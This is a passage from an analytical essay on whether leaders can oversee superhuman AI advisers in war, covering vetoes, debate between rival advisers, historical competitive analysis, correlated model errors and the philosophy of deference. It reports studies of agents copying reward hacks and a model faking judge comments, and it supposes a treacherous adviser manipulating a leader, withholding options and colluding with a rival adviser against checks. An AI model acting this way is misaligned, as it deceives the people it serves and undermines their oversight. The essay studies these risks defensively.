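Blocking one bad plan may not prevent the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see one another's work. Nearly all of them copied a teammate's cheat when it was labeled "accepted", and most copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". Some agents then moved to a new problem with no record of anyone cheating. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared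 with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

These agents were cheating on automated checks, so the results may not apply to military planning. But if an adviser consists of many agents sharing their work, as some military systems do, a rejected plan could stay in the shared record and influence later plans.

A treacherous adviser can also keep proposing new versions of a plan that the leader has blocked. If the leader blocks 30 percent of treacherous plans and the adviser offers five versions of one, the chance that the leader blocks all five is only about 1 in 400, assuming he judges each version independently. He could prevent this by investigating the adviser after every veto. But in the original example, only 30 of his 1,020 vetoes stop a treacherous plan, so about 97 percent of the investigations would find nothing wrong. Investigating every veto would be practical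 only if he used the veto rarely.

### When doing nothing is what the adviser wants

The off-switch game gives a cancelled action a value of 0, but in war stopping is often unsafe. Suppose cancelling the raid lets the enemy attack first, an outcome worth −15. Waiting for the leader's decision is then better than acting at once only if he errs less than about 8 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when cancelling is worth 0.

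A misaligned adviser could take advantage of this. If it wanted the country to lose, it could recommend delay until the enemy was ready. It could also describe a necessary defensive move in such alarming terms that a cautious leader vetoed it. A veto doesn't help against bad advice to wait, because the leader would still have to choose what to do instead. A veto also doesn't help if the adviser never mentions an option, such as a ceasefire that the enemy would accept.

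### Being argued out of a veto

An adviser that can't remove the leader's veto may still persuade him not to use it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result shows that an AI could talk a president into a war. A president has staff, more time and much more to lose than a donor does. But an adviser would have advantages that a canvasser lacks, including years of conversations from which to learn what convinces this leader.

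In the original insurance example, suppose the adviser talks the leader out of two-thirds of his vetoes of treacherous plans. The leader then blocks only 10 percent of them, the same as for sound plans, and the veto is worth having only if a treacherous plan does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. He would do as well by vetoing plans at random. Refusing to listen to the adviser wouldn't solve the problem, because he would also reject good arguments for sound plans.

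This is a serious problem for Cohen's unequal dialogue. A leader who doubts a loyal adviser's plan should explain his doubts and ask again, but if the adviser is misaligned, he would be telling it which arguments to answer. For the few decisions that pass the insurance test, the leader could write down beforehand what evidence would justify the action, such as confirmation from two separate intelligence sources. He could also ask for a decision from someone who has read the plan but never spoken to the adviser, or consult a rival adviser. These precautions would sometimes delay a sound plan, so they make little sense for routine raids.

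### A veto that nobody uses

If an adviser gives good advice for years, the leader it advises may never need to veto it. He would keep the legal power to do so but, like the Patriot operators in 2003, might not know when to use it. His staff would have little reason to prepare alternative plans, and officers who had never run a campaign without the adviser might not know how to.

A leader who always approves also gives an adviser less reason to wait for his decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that even a cooperative robot has less incentive to consult a person whose answer it can predict.

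Vetoing sound plans for practice would be harmful in a war, so the leader would do better to practise in exercises. A separate team could write plans that look sound but secretly serve the enemy, mix them with genuine recommendations, and count how many of each he blocks. This would replace the invented 30 and 10 percent with measurements of his own performance. The measurements would probably be too optimistic, because a superhuman adviser could disguise a treacherous plan better than the team could. But if he couldn't catch the team's plans, he would know that his veto was poor protection against a treacherous adviser.

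## Can competing advisers help leaders judge advice they could not produce?

A leader who can't recognise a bad plan on his own might recognise it after a rival adviser has attacked it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A patient who couldn't make a diagnosis can still notice when one of two doctors can't answer the other's objection. Clemenceau chose between Foch and Pétain in much this way, though he knew a good deal about war by then.

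Governments sometimes organise such arguments through competitive analysis, in which separate teams argue for rival assessments or strategies before the person who decides. The two best-known examples, both American and from the Cold War, turned out very differently.

### Project Solarium

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, many Republicans wanted to abandon containment, the policy of stopping Soviet expansion without trying to reverse it. Eisenhower ordered three teams to each develop a strategy and argue for it in front of him. They worked for about five weeks at the National War College, according to Hudson's *Solarium at 70*.

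One team, led by George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised containment, argued for continuing it. A second proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if Moscow crossed it. A third argued for rolling back Soviet power by means including covert and military action. All three teams worked from the same intelligence. In a memo on staffing the project, Eisenhower asked government departments for "highest quality personnel", and an attached list matched people to the strategy they would have to argue.

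The teams presented their cases on 16 July, and Eisenhower then summed up the discussion. His assistant Robert Cutler recorded him saying that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. Kennan later recalled that the summary showed Eisenhower was intellectually ahead of everyone else in the room. In the minutes, published by the U.S. Department of State, Eisenhower praises all three presentations. The council's staff then summarized the reports, and representatives of the teams approved the summaries, according to Lay's *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*.

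The new policy, NSC 162/2, followed in October and listed a Solarium memo among its references (National Security Council, 1953). It kept containment, as Kennan's team wanted, but also relied heavily on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which was closer to the second team's strategy. It kept some of the third team's covert pressure on the Soviet bloc. The council ruled out most of the rest of that team's programme because it concluded that the United States could not detach the main Soviet satellites in Europe without a war or Moscow's consent. The opening passage, which Alpha History reproduces, added Eisenhower's own concern that the United States should meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening its economy.

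Solarium gave every option a capable advocate, including one that Eisenhower probably disliked. But it is weak evidence that debate helps a leader who could not have produced the advice, because Eisenhower could probably have written any of the three reports himself. He had commanded the Allied invasion of France and then NATO's forces in Europe. He may also have already known what he wanted, and used the contest so that the supporters of rollback would lose in a fair argument.

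### Team B

In the mid-1970s, critics of the CIA thought its annual estimates understated the Soviet threat. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed letting outsiders study the same secret evidence and write a rival assessment. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed in 1976. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* describes three panels, which examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet air defences and Soviet aims. The panel on aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

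Pipes's panel, Team B, described its task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the CIA thought. According to CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, the organisers deliberately chose its members from critics who already believed this. No panel had the job of arguing that the CIA was exaggerating. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists among those present Paul Wolfowitz, who 27 years later dismissed General Shinseki's estimate for Iraq.

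Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans, who mostly saw nuclear weapons as a way to deter war.

Some of Team B's claims about weapons were badly wrong. It suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that nobody had noticed. If a lack of evidence can support that claim, it is hard to see what could count against it.

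The claims about Soviet aims are harder to judge. Pipes defended them ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. The online encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes a more recent defender, who admits that the team made mistakes but thinks Russian sources have proved it "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". Soviet officers did make detailed plans for fighting a nuclear war, which supports Team B's claims about doctrine. But armies plan for many wars that their governments hope to avoid, so the plans don't show that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war.

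In 1989 the CIA reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. On that question, Team B was pushing the agency to raise estimates that were already too high.

The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the episode without trying to decide whose estimates were right. According to a summary of its findings, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the committee considered outside review legitimate and some of the technical criticisms valid. But it found that the panel on aims represented "only one segment" of opinion, which made the panel's work less valuable.

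### Why the two contests differed

Eisenhower's three teams each had to make the best case for a strategy. In 1976, a team of advocates faced CIA analysts whose job was to give a balanced estimate, and no team argued the opposite case. A leader who split the difference between the two would have ended up too close to the advocates' position.

Solarium also had a judge who would make the decision and bear the consequences. Team B had no comparable judge: Bush ran the agency under attack, the advisory board had criticized the CIA's estimate before proposing the contest, and President Ford lost the election that November. Team B's conclusions reached the newspapers before the end of the year, so the public judged them without seeing the secret evidence. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that three of the team's members also had leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, which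 campaigned to alert Americans to the Soviet threat.

These are only two cases, and they involved different kinds of questions. Eisenhower's teams argued over what to do, which depends partly on values, while Team B and the CIA argued over facts.

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that leaders manage disagreements among their officials instead of merely tolerating them. For this to work, a leader has to ensure that someone argues for each serious option, give extra help to advocates who have less expertise or influence than their rivals, and watch for signs that the process is failing. The Team B contest did not meet the first of these conditions, because nobody argued that the estimates were too alarming. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review of thirty years of research on George's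 idea, finds that such practices have helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that governments have applied them unevenly, which makes them hard to evaluate.

### Real and pretended disagreement

Team B's members at least believed what they argued, and experiments suggest this matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes a study by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Most of each group favoured a low sum, and one member argued for a high one. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but the real dissenter made people think more widely about the case, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more reasons for their original view.

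Real dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each person knew different facts, so the group had to pool them to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even if every one of those preferences was wrong, because disagreement made them share more of what they knew.

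Pretended disagreement still has some uses. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared 25 groups that either had a devil's advocate or debated two rival plans. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans.

AI advisers complicate this distinction because a leader can order the same model to argue for any side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe. A leader who assigns a model to defend a blockade it doesn't believe in might therefore reject the blockade because the model made a weak case for it.

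### How debate could stretch a judge's ability

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns attacking each other's claims. A person then decides which system gave more true and useful information, and that system wins. The proposal depends on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

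Go shows why competing advisers might help. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good. But he can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, ask the first to answer that, and continue until the game ends. He then only has to count the score.

Debate can also reduce a huge calculation to one small check. Suppose an adviser adds up the fuel that 1,024 convoys will deliver and says it is enough for a campaign, and a rival says the total is false. The leader asks the first adviser for the total for each half of the convoys. If the overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false, and the rival challenges that half. After ten such steps only one convoy is left, and the leader can check its loading record. An honest adviser's figure will match the record whichever halves the rival challenged, but if the original total was false, the last figure will not match.

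Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A judge without help can settle only the questions he can work out in a reasonable time. If one adviser gives him answers with evidence, he can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. If two perfectly skilled opponents debate in front of him, he can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. "Reasonable" here means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nearly all computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than the other two classes, though nobody has proved that it is larger at all.

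The judge also needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debater who writes out every step of a calculation and an opponent who points to one step as false. For a calculation with about a million simple logical steps, the judge needs to read only 23 binary digits. Twenty identify the step to check, and the other three are that step's two inputs and its result.

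These proofs assume that the judge can check the last step himself. In a war, the argument may depend on whether the enemy will surrender if its capital falls, and no record can confirm that. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Chance causes another problem, because a dishonest adviser could describe a campaign in which every piece of luck is plausible but the whole sequence is almost impossible. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) extends the theory to systems that involve chance, but it doesn't give a leader the odds that a particular enemy will surrender.

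### What judges have managed in practice

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported encouraging results from the first large experiment with modern models. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they had not read. Some judges followed a three-round debate in which two AI debaters that had read the story argued for opposite answers, and software checked that their quotations were genuine. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

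| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. A leader who worries that his adviser could persuade him of anything therefore has a reason to add a competing adviser.

But the debaters could win by showing the judge passages he had not seen, whereas a leader often has the evidence but can't understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on all nine. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote, judges who heard a debate did only slightly better than judges who answered alone, or no better.

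Both experiments also made the lone adviser look worse than a superhuman one would be, because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. If an adviser is right 95 percent of the time on such questions, a leader who always follows it will do better than judges who are right 88 percent of the time after a debate. In another part of their study, Kenton and colleagues let the AI choose which answer to defend. Judges who heard only one adviser found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Judges who heard a debate were much better at rejecting its wrong answers but slightly more likely to reject its right ones. Like a veto, debate therefore protects a leader from some bad advice but also leads him to reject some good advice.

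Later experiments tested people who started with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate made people 6.9 percentage points more accurate in judging claims about COVID-19, while a single adviser made them 1.3 points less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, and a single adviser made no significant difference.

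That is a real improvement, but 58 percent is not much better than tossing a coin. Combining several people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. A head of government could use this by asking each minister for a written verdict before the cabinet starts talking.

He could not safely leave the judging to a weaker AI. In the same study, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but may have made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped AI judges in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.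 Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a leader with little time might get most of it from one independent critique.

### Two advisers with the same mistake

Competing advisers can expose an error only if at least one of them doesn't share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

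Suppose two advisers are each wrong in 10 cases out of 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case out of 100, and with three equally likely wrong answers, they would choose the same one in about one case out of 300. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time. They would then give the same wrong answer in 3 cases out of 100, about nine times as often. A leader who looked closely only when the advisers disagreed would miss all of these shared errors.

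Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on one of them all 37 chose the same wrong answer. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best jury of three AI judges was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

Most of these were small or older models answering test questions, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems or to war. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Two superhuman advisers would make fewer mistakes than today's models, but they might share a larger proportion of them.

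Ordering one model to attack another's plan should help more than asking both for an opinion, because the attacker has to search for flaws it might otherwise miss. Khan and colleagues got their good results from debates between copies of the same model. But the attacker can't expose an assumption it shares. If both models learned the same false theory of how Chinese commanders behave, neither would challenge it.

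### Rhetoric and collusion

Judges may also reward the better speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Overall, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second.

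Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their choice were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Attention to evidence may not have caused the difference, since more careful readers might be more likely both to focus on evidence and to choose correctly. Still, a leader's staff could easily ask both advisers to list the facts that would settle the dispute.

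Training can teach advisers to exploit a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to convince a weaker AI judge that its answers to mathematics problems were correct. Without an opponent, the model learned tricks such as writing comments that seemed to come from the judge, and its answers got worse even as its scores rose. Adding a critic largely prevented this. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long arguments. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them.

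Two advisers could also cooperate against the leader. Irving and colleagues designed debate so that one side's gain is the other's loss, but they recognised that a misaligned system might tamper with the contest so that both sides always win. Even without tampering, if both advisers wanted fewer people checking their work, each might gain more by staying silent when the other asked for fewer checks than by winning the argument. A leader can make cooperation harder by using models from different developers and letting them communicate only through the written debate. The leader's staff could also occasionally insert a serious flaw in one adviser's plan, without telling either adviser, and see whether the other reports it.

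### A Solarium with AI teams

Suppose a president has a week to decide whether to blockade, bomb or negotiate with an enemy. He could assign each strategy to two AI teams built on different developers' models, so that a good strategy isn't rejected because one team argued for it badly. Another team could propose any strategy, in case the best one wasn't on the list. Every team would get the same intelligence and statement of the president's aims. A rival team would then write one short critique of each plan. Staff would check the quotations and figures, and give the papers to each minister in a different order.

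AI advisers might do their part in an hour, while Solarium's teams needed five weeks. Leaders would not need long to read the arguments either, since the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment were at most about 600 words. But a faster debate can't produce missing facts, such as whether the nuclear warheads had reached Cuba in October 1962. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward a debater who successfully argues that a question can't yet be settled.

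This arrangement would avoid several of Team B's failures. Every option would have an advocate, and no advocate would face a neutral expert. The advocates would be about equally skilled, which is one of George's conditions and hard to arrange with people. They would have no political campaign to join afterwards. Fewer people would know the conclusions, so a leak would be less likely, although a single stolen file could contain the whole debate.

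Other failures could easily happen again, because somebody would still choose the models and write their instructions. If an official ordered a team to show that the enemy was more dangerous than the intelligence suggested, it would probably produce a more persuasive case than Pipes's panel did, whatever the truth was. It could also treat missing evidence as a sign of a well-kept secret, and a president who already wanted to bomb might find that convincing. A second team with the opposite instructions would cost very little. In 1976 such a team would have argued that the CIA was overstating the Soviet build-up, and the CIA's own review later found that it had been.

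## When is deference rational, and when is it abdication?

A president could hear rival teams of advisers and still face a recommendation he can't judge. Suppose enemy aircraft are gathering within range of his fleet, and his AI adviser recommends a limited strike on two radar stations, which would kill about forty people. The adviser puts the chance of a wider war at 10 percent if he strikes and 25 percent if he waits. The president suspects that bombing makes war more likely, but he can't find a flaw in the adviser's reasoning or name a fact it lacks, and its record is much better than his. If he orders the strike because the adviser recommended it, he is deferring, and philosophers disagree about when that is reasonable.

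### Letting a better judge replace your reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument for deference. He held that an authority is legitimate if people do what they already have reason to do more reliably by following it than by judging for themselves. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, calls this the service conception and admits that many people found it implausible. The president already has reason to protect his fleet and avoid a wider war. If he would achieve both more reliably by following the adviser, Raz's standard favours following it. (The adviser can't command him, so he would be choosing to treat its advice as he might treat an order.)

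Raz held that an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons rather than adding to them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls his reasoning for this the track record argument. Suppose the president first makes up his own mind, then gives the adviser's view extra weight, but still sides with himself in some disagreements. He would make mistakes as rarely as the adviser when he sides with it, but as often as before when he sides with himself, so he would do better to follow the adviser every time.

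In the earlier example, the adviser is right in 90 decisions out of 100, the leader is right in 70, and they disagree 34 times. If the leader overrides the adviser in 10 of those disagreements, chosen no better than at random, he will be right about 84 times instead of 90.

Raz assumes that the person has no other relevant information. A leader who could tell which disagreements he was likely to be right about would do better to trust his own judgment in those cases. But the bail judges and radiologists mostly couldn't tell, so in practice Raz's argument is stronger than this assumption makes it seem.

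The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's view from action to belief. On her account, the president should also believe that the strike makes war less likely, and should stop weighing his own reasons for doubting it, though he doesn't have to forget them. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light still knows he is in a hurry, but he doesn't weigh his hurry against the law.

Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which people and rats predict whether a red or a green light will flash. If green flashes 75 percent of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to choose green only 75 percent of the time, so they are right about 63 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

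A president can accept Raz's view without accepting Zagzebski's. He could order the strike while still doubting it, just as officers often carry out orders they think are mistaken.

### When the authority goes badly wrong

Lackey thinks that people who replace their own reasons with an authority's word have no defence against a bad authority. She imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, whom she regards as a moral authority, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything she knows about men and women, she has nothing left to show her that he is wrong.

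Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can destroy the authority of the person who makes it. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you would trust the doctor less than your own belief that this is too many. Lackey replies that you could recognize the advice as outrageous only by weighing it against other things you know, which Zagzebski's view doesn't allow.

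Lackey seems right, but her point helps the president less than it helps the patient. *Preemptive Authority* describes a widely shared intuition that an obviously false claim is an excellent reason to dispute an expert's authority. That intuition is safe to rely on when the advice is to take 4,000 pills, because almost anyone can recognise the overdose. It is much less safe when the adviser forecasts how an enemy will react to losing two radar stations. Some of a superhuman adviser's best advice may look absurd, as AlphaGo's move 37 did.

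Lackey also argues that some policies would do better than always following an authority, such as following it except when you are certain, or know, that it is wrong. Refusing advice you know to be wrong would help, but a president can't always distinguish knowing from feeling certain. If he feels certain that the advice is wrong in five decisions out of a hundred, and is right about only two of them, refusing it in all five makes his record worse.

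A more useful objection of hers is that someone who always follows an authority gets the same results whether he discards his own reasons or keeps them and lets the authority's word outweigh them. The president therefore loses nothing on the day of the strike by keeping his doubts, and he can later compare them with what happened. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's view a "Hobbesian approach", after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted subjects to submit their judgment to a sovereign's.

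In later work, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey describes an expert who exploits the people who trust him. A misaligned adviser would be such an expert. Hexsel defends a narrower rule, which lets people disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, and argues that it doesn't leave them defenseless against a predatory expert. This rule helps, but a skilled predator would try to keep its worst advice outside the cases where people may disagree.

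### How a novice could pick an adviser

Suppose a second AI system advises the president to wait. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who can't judge the subject himself could reasonably trust one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of bias, and past results.

Novices have trouble using arguments because only a specialist can check many of the premises. Goldman thinks a novice can still notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other doesn't. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give them too. They are an even poorer sign with AI advisers, which usually give such answers whether they are right or wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that seeing a model's step-by-step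 reasoning can lead people to think the model knows better than they do, and to defer to it.

Agreement is useful only if it is partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his word. He shows with probability theory that a second adviser's agreement is evidence only if:

P(second agrees | first recommends the strike and it is wise) > P(second agrees | first recommends the strike and it is unwise)

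Suppose the president thinks the odds are four to one that the strike is wise. Suppose also that the second system would endorse 90 percent of the first one's good recommendations and 60 percent of its bad ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 90/60, which makes them six to one and raises his confidence from 80 to about 86 percent. If it would endorse 90 percent of the bad ones too, its agreement would not change the odds.

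According to Goldman, credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. That is a problem if the adviser is better than its examiners. Generals grading its plans might mark down those they didn't understand, much as the physicists' errors at first made some of Astra's correct answers look wrong.

Bias is often easier for a novice to investigate. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The president can find out who built the adviser, who profits from its use and who wrote its instructions. If the air force supplied it, he should remember that air forces tend to believe bombing is effective.

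Goldman thinks an expert's past results may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can check an expert's prediction. The president can check whether a wider war follows the strike, but he can't see what would have happened if he had waited. This is one reason it is hard to prove that an adviser is better at war.

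*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether novices can reach better-justified opinions when experts disagree. But a president can have an AI adviser tested far more thoroughly than a patient can test a doctor.

### Deferring to an AI

Some philosophers doubt that an AI system can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even highly accurate systems lack genuine expertise, and that their accuracy does not give people a duty to rely on their predictions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks a system can qualify as an authority if it is reliable and in a better position to know than its user. Lange's standard is more useful for the president's decision, because it can be reasonable to rely on something that has no expertise, as people rely on a thermometer for the temperature.

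Lange nevertheless thinks that replacing one's own reasons with an AI's verdict is more dangerous than replacing them with a human expert's. A system's success can lead people to assume that it has considered whatever they know. The system may also show none of the hesitation that reveals when a human expert is struggling.

Lange's alternative is to defer by default but hold back in four situations:

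- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A person or system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system may not have considered.

Before ordering the strike, the president should worry most about whether the adviser has proved reliable at predicting how governments react, not just at choosing targets. If the second system is about as reliable as the first, its advice to wait is another reason to hold back.

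If neither problem arises and the other conditions don't apply, a president who follows Lange will order the strike, as Raz and Zagzebski would want, but unlike a president who follows them, he will keep looking for signs that he should stop deferring. This makes Lange's view the most practical of the three, though it demands a lot of attention from a busy president. In 2025, Lange thought few AI systems would easily qualify for such deference.

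### Deferring on right and wrong

The president also has to decide whether avoiding a wider war justifies killing forty people. Suppose the adviser judges that it does, but the killing still seems wrong to the president. People who readily defer to doctors about medicine often think it odd to defer to anyone about morality.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that we have no uncontroversial way to check who is good at moral judgment. We can test an astronomer's prediction by waiting for the eclipse, but no later event will show whether a military objective justified forty deaths.

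Paulina Sliwa replies that moral advice is useful because people are biased. Someone who suspects his judgment can't rely on thinking longer to fix it, because the same bias may affect that thinking too. The president may care too little about foreign conscripts, or too much about the next election. An adviser's objection to the strike could then stop him from doing something he would later recognise as wrong.

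Sliwa's argument is more persuasive when the adviser objects to a killing than when the adviser approves one. A leader who holds back because the adviser objects may be too scrupulous, but a leader who orders a killing that seems wrong to him only because the adviser approves has ignored a doubt that might have saved forty people. This is only a rough guide, since people can also die when a leader holds back.

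The president also has to explain the decision, which he may be unable to do if he simply deferred to his adviser. In an example from Lackey, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a trusted colleague. She may know that it is true, but she hasn't seen his scans and can't answer his questions. Lackey thinks she isn't in a position to tell him this as an expert. A president who could tell the families of the dead only that his adviser had judged the strike proportionate would be in a similar position.

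A leader can rely on a superhuman adviser to estimate how many people will die and to point out moral considerations he has overlooked. He has to decide for himself how much weight those considerations deserve, because that is a question about aims.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Even knowing best about everything would not give an adviser the right to decide. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the belief that it would the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he points out that a doctor may know which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your consent. He thinks political power needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this standard to a proposal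 to give economists more votes, which some citizens could reasonably reject because they doubt that economists know best. Citizens could doubt an AI adviser in the same way.

Estlund thinks democratic decisions deserve obedience partly because the process tends to produce better decisions than chance would. Fairness alone would not justify choosing an election over a coin toss, which is also fair. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even if the jailer thinks it is wrong. Generals should likewise accept a president's veto of a strike even if the veto is a mistake.

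The comparison also suggests limits on how a president should use his authority. A verdict would deserve much less respect if the jurors had tossed a coin or automatically voted as the prosecution's expert told them to. The same is true of a president's decisions if he overrides his adviser on a whim or approves everything the adviser recommends.

The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), replying that actually knowing best seems a much better claim to rule than belonging to the larger group. Caplan also describes a response by the philosopher Jason Brennan in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan accepts that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to rule but thinks ignorance can disqualify people from holding power over others.

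Raz's view may not give the adviser authority either. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's directives are useful only if people can identify the expert more easily than they can judge the question themselves. If citizens have reason to follow different experts, no single expert has authority over all of them.

Peter Feaver applies a similar principle to war when he says that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes him as saying that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge". In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), Feaver calls this the principal norm for democracies but says it strains military professionalism. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) asks whether military leaders do enough to reduce the number of times civilians are wrong, a question that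 an AI adviser's developers should also ask about themselves.

The people who die from a wrong override also have a claim. Suppose the president vetoes the strike without much thought, the enemy attacks, and 300 sailors die. His right to be wrong is a good answer to a general who wanted to make the decision himself, but not to the sailors' families, who can say that he had better advice and no good reason to reject it. People killed in a careless strike never had a vote, and their families would have much the same complaint.

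These complaints don't give the adviser a right to decide, but they mean the president owes the people at risk a careful decision.

### Five tests for abdication

These arguments suggest five tests. A leader is deferring if he passes all of them, even if he can't evaluate the recommendation, and has started to abdicate if he fails any.

- He sets the aims, including how much a soldier's or a foreigner's life counts against the purpose of the war.
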